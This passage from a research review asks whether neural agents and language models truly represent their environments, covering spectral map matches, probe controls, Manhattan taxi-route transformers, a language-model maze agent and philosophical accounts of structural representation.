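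An agent that needed the structure may still not understand its environment, because it may hold the structure in a form that serves only one purpose. The largely inert maps that Lepori and colleagues found in language models are a reason for caution. A taxi driver who knows every street in her city surely understands the streets even if she cannot draw a map of them, so this standard could be too strict. The example is persuasive, but our evidence that she understands the streets is her driving.

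### How far a match should shift belief

Bayes' rule makes the problem with the argument precise. The odds that an agent has grasped the structure, once we have seen a match, are the earlier odds multiplied by

(probability of a match if it has grasped the structure) / (probability of a match if it has not).

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers below are only illustrative. The last column assumes that we began undecided, at 50%.

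| Match likely with grasp | Match likely without grasp | Odds multiplied by | Belief after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 45% |

A trained match is close to the case in the top row. The 90% is also an assumption, as the bottom row illustrates. If good agents often represent interchangeable branches alike, as Halvagal and colleagues' value-learning agents did, a match could count slightly against understanding.

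If a match had a 90% chance of appearing in an agent that understands its environment and a 60% chance in one that doesn't, a missing match would be more informative than a match. It would multiply the odds of understanding by 10/40, or 0.25, and lower belief that the agent understands from 50% to 20%.

Repeating the experiment doesn't necessarily help. Ten random seeds that all show the match would each multiply the odds by 1.5 only if the matches were independent evidence. If averaging over neighbours produces the pattern, every seed will show it. A different kind of test adds more. Suppose an agent reroutes around a new wall 80% of the time if it understands the layout and 20% of the time otherwise. Rerouting successfully then multiplies the odds by 4, and the two results together multiply them by 6, provided that they don't share a cause other than understanding.

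### Controls for false matches

A control is useful if it makes a match less likely when the agent doesn't understand its environment. The simplest control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and averaged its activity at each intersection. From these averages, a linear decoder predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not seen, explaining 98.8% of the variance in each. When the transformer had random weights, the decoder still explained 53% of the variance in latitude and 47% in longitude, probably because nearby intersections occur in rides with similar origins and destinations, which makes their averages similar even before training.

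A raw-input baseline applies the same comparison to the inputs themselves, as Fang and Rajan did for their state vectors. It should also include simple combinations of inputs, such as the average of each state's input with those of its neighbours, because a single round of this averaging can produce a map.

Shuffled graphs test whether the comparison is too flexible. The researcher keeps the number of connections at each state, changes which states they join, and scores the network against the eigenvectors of the new graph. Some agreement is inevitable, because a random ten-dimensional subspace over 100 states contains, on average, a tenth of the squared length of any pattern. If the network matches the shuffled graph almost as well as the real one, the match is weak evidence of understanding. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports a related control, in which geography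 probes are trained on randomly permuted targets, with ten permutations for each task.

Probes need a further control because they can learn things that the network has not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On an older language model, ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its nearly identical result on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. For a maze, the control would replace each state's eigenvector value with a fixed random number.

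Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags and looked the least selective of those tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. Random tags are easy to learn from a representation that clearly distinguishes every word. Similarly, random numbers would be easy to learn from a network that distinguishes every state of a maze, and distinguishing states is part of having a good map.

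Random labels can also test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them to check whether probes detect only how far along a chain of reasoning a state comes from. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at that position. In a maze, the same controls could use distance from the start instead of position, to check whether a probe detects only how long the agent has been walking.

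Even a match that passes the shuffled-graph and random-label controls could be a by-product, as Llama's grid of words may be.

### Three claims and four changes to the environment

"The agent understands its environment" can mean that the agent's network encodes connectivity, that the network encodes metric geometry, or that the agent acts on what the network encodes. Researchers can distinguish these claims by changing the environment.

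Four rooms are arranged in a square and numbered 1 to 4 in order, with doors connecting rooms 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. An agent walking at random uses the two doors in each room equally often. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The table shows what should happen after each of four changes if the network encodes the feature in question. The last column shows what should happen if an agent with a goal bases its actions on the layout. These are predictions from the definitions, not experimental results.

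| Change | Eigenvectors | Decoded coordinates | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall off the door between rooms 4 and 1 | Rooms 4 and 1 move to opposite ends of the smoothest non-constant eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is 0.586 | No change | The trip from 4 to 1 takes three steps instead of one |
| Make the passage between rooms 2 and 3 ten times longer, but still one step | No change | Rooms 2 and 3 move apart | No change if each step costs the same; the agent avoids the passage if each metre has a cost |
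| Add a portal between rooms 1 and 3 | The pattern that separates 1 from 3 rises from eigenvalue 2 to 4; the one that separates 2 from 4 stays at 2 | No change | The trip from 1 to 3 takes one step instead of two |
| Make the door between rooms 1 and 4 open only from room 1 | The door becomes a weaker link, but still a two-way one | No change | The trip from 1 to 4 still takes one step; the trip back takes three |

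A network that encodes connectivity should respond to the wall and the portal but not to the longer passage, while one that encodes only coordinates should respond only to the longer passage. If the two ends of a portal move closer together in the decoded "coordinates", the decoder was probably reading connectivity.

Suppose the door between rooms 1 and 4 becomes one-way, and the random walker stays in room 4 when it tries the blocked side. It then spends 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its time in rooms 1 to 4. Before the change, 12.5% of all its steps crossed the door in each direction. Afterwards, 5% cross it from room 1 and none from room 4. The symmetrised Laplacian averages these two figures, so the link's weight falls from 0.125 to 0.025. Because that weight is the same in both directions, it doesn't show which way the door opens. An agent that handles the door correctly must have this information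 from elsewhere, so its success would be evidence of understanding but not evidence that the match explains it.

For such a test to work, the researcher should fit the decoder before the change and keep it fixed afterwards, because a new decoder could hide a shift in the representation. The eigenvectors should be computed from the same exploring policy before and after, apart from the moves that the change adds or removes. The agent has to find out about the change, either through experience or from its input. If it can then practise every trip, it may simply learn new habits. It is better to show the agent the wall from one side and then start it somewhere else, on a trip it has not made since the wall appeared.

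If the environment changes and the agent's representation changes correctly but its behaviour doesn't, the agent may not be using the representation. Even if both change, the representation may not be the cause of the new behaviour. To show that it is, the researcher has to alter the representation directly and check that the agent acts as though the environment had changed.

### Route models that fail under detours

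The best-studied case that pairs representation with behaviour uses Manhattan taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences containing an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Some models were trained on shortest paths and others on random walks. All learned to predict the next turn.

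Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested longer sequences. In the compression test, two different routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. In the detour test, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and checked whether the model still produced a valid route. The table combines their results with later measurements by Beckmann and colleagues.

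| Measure | Shortest-path model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | About 100% | About 100% |
| Current intersection decoded, average accuracy | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes, random detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
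| Next intersection decoded for a given move (Beckmann) | 23.5% | 89.2% |

An untrained transformer scored 10% on the average decoding measure, so the decoding result passed one of the standard controls. It still did not indicate that the shortest-path model would break down when only one turn in ten was wrong.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann and colleagues disagree. They edited that model's activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then produced the correct move from the new position. It produced that move in 8% of scenes when they used the representation of a random intersection instead, and never without the edit. They argue that the model has a faithful map and uses it, but sometimes fails to track the taxi's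 position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of its activity, and the signal for the current one weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal, which is rare in training.

Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the success rate in their version of the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their diagnosis, though more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The shortest-path model differs because both its map and its behaviour were poor.

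Detours also leave the street map unchanged, so the test measures whether a model can keep track of its location on unusual routes. It has no equivalent to any of the four changes in the table of rooms. Training also affects performance on detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used the same random walks but trained for six passes over the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer then produced valid routes 85% of the time with random detours at 75% of turns, although the test routes were shorter. Adding a loss for predicting the model's own next internal state raised this to 95%, as did a loss for predicting several turns ahead.

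The random-walk model's representations of intersections group mainly by which moves are legal there and only weakly by location, whereas the smooth eigenvectors group neighbours regardless of their legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues did not compare the two, but a comparison based on the directions in which the model's activity varies most might well find a poor match, even though the model has a faithful map and uses it. A linear decoder would probably find a closer match, since it can recover coordinates so accurately.

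### A language model agent's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model agent acts on its own picture of a maze. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, received a complete grid as text and moved towards a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from fully open to maze-like.

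The researchers trained probes to predict what was in each cell from the model's activity and the cell's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer identified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on the same grids. It placed the agent and the goal within about two cells of their true positions but recovered walls poorly.

They infer from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. A simpler explanation is that the linear probe adds a score for the activity to a score for the coordinates, so for any given kind of content it ranks the cells in the same order in every grid. It couldn't locate a moving agent even if the activity contained the agent's exact coordinates. A random-label control would make the other probe's result easier to interpret, given how much Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe could memorise.

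The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's actions were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true grid, so the decoded map explains the actions less well than the prompt does. Of the agent's mistakes, an average of 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this to suggest that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of direction. The figure needs a baseline, though, because a random move will often agree with almost any map. If the goal lies diagonally across an open space, for example, two of the four moves are optimal.

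The results by wall density matter most for judging whether the agent represents connectivity. In open grids, 94.6% of actions were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 65.8% in the most maze-like grids. An agent in an open grid needs to know only its own position and its goal's, not where walls are. The evidence therefore favours a rough metric map over a representation of which cells connect.

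It is also unclear whether the agent uses the information the probes decode. The researchers replaced the agent's activity with activity from an altered grid. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced activity at every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or immediately before the action. Replacing activity at single layers, at the tokens where they had trained the probes, had no effect.

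### Whether representation requires use

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent something. Morgan (2013) describes a tradition that appeals to isomorphism or abstract structural resemblance, where relations between the internal states mirror relations between the things they stand for. On the simplest version of this view, an agent's internal states would represent the state graph if they matched it closely enough.

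Resemblance between a network's activity and its environment is easy to produce. Suppose each of four cells in a corridor is assigned a different pattern of activity, and two patterns count as "adjacent" whenever their cells are adjacent. The patterns then mirror the corridor perfectly, whatever the network has learned. A match to the eigenvectors is harder to obtain because the researcher chooses the measure of similarity in advance. But the rest of the network may be insensitive to that kind of similarity, in which case it doesn't use the resemblance the researcher has measured.

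Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* answers this by requiring a correspondence that the system can exploit. The relations between internal states must affect how the system processes them, and the relations they mirror must matter to what the system is doing. Beckmann and colleagues cite this condition and argue that their edits of the taxi's position satisfy it. The latitude and longitude in that model don't yet meet the condition, because although a decoder can read them almost perfectly, the researchers report no evidence that the model uses them in that form.

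*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a similar position on language models. A correspondence with the world is not enough for representation, but one that plays the right role could be. Whether text-trained models have any such correspondences is an open empirical question.

Path-star models trained only on edges may be the best case for correspondence without use. Their embeddings grouped the nodes of each arm before the models had any practice at finding paths, and it seems odd to say that the embeddings began to represent the arms only when that practice started. Someone who thinks representation requires use can reply that the embeddings already had a narrower use, since they helped to predict neighbours. On either view, the grouping was evidence of what the model could soon learn to do.

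Rupert (2021) objected to Shea's account in a symposium paper, *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*. Shea's (2022) reply, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes the objection as being that Shea takes too narrow a view of what the cognitive sciences explain. Elisabeth Camp pressed Shea on what exactly qualifies as a structural representation. That question also arises for the eigenvectors, since a network could exploit the order of rooms along one eigenvector and ignore the rest of the match.

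### Whether a representation's origin matters

Origin matters in Shea's account because what a system represents depends partly on its functions, which come from processes such as learning or natural selection that favoured certain outcomes. If an exact copy of a trained network formed by chance, it would at first have no such functions.

This requirement, however, doesn't separate trained matches from emergent ones. Training on a spectral objective also favours an outcome, namely producing the eigenvectors. If the same network later controls a robot, and further training keeps whatever helps the robot reach its goals, the eigenvectors can acquire a function in navigation. But a match that emerged through averaging may never have helped the network do anything.

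Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one learned them from a spectral objective and the other from reward. They will respond identically to every test, whether it is a wall, a portal or an edit of their activity. If understanding consists in what an agent can do, they understand equally well. How a network was trained matters to a researcher who has seen only the match, because it affects how surprising the match is. Once the researcher knows how the network responds to all these tests, knowing how it was trained provides no further evidence about its abilities.

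An agent can rely on a representation that was deliberately trained into it. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in unfamiliar arenas. Some were also trained to predict their position relative to their starting point. Removing this objective made no difference in small arenas but lowered performance in large ones, where the agents could no longer predict their position well. This suggests that the agents had come to depend on the spatial information they were trained to predict, although that information was coordinates, not eigenvectors.
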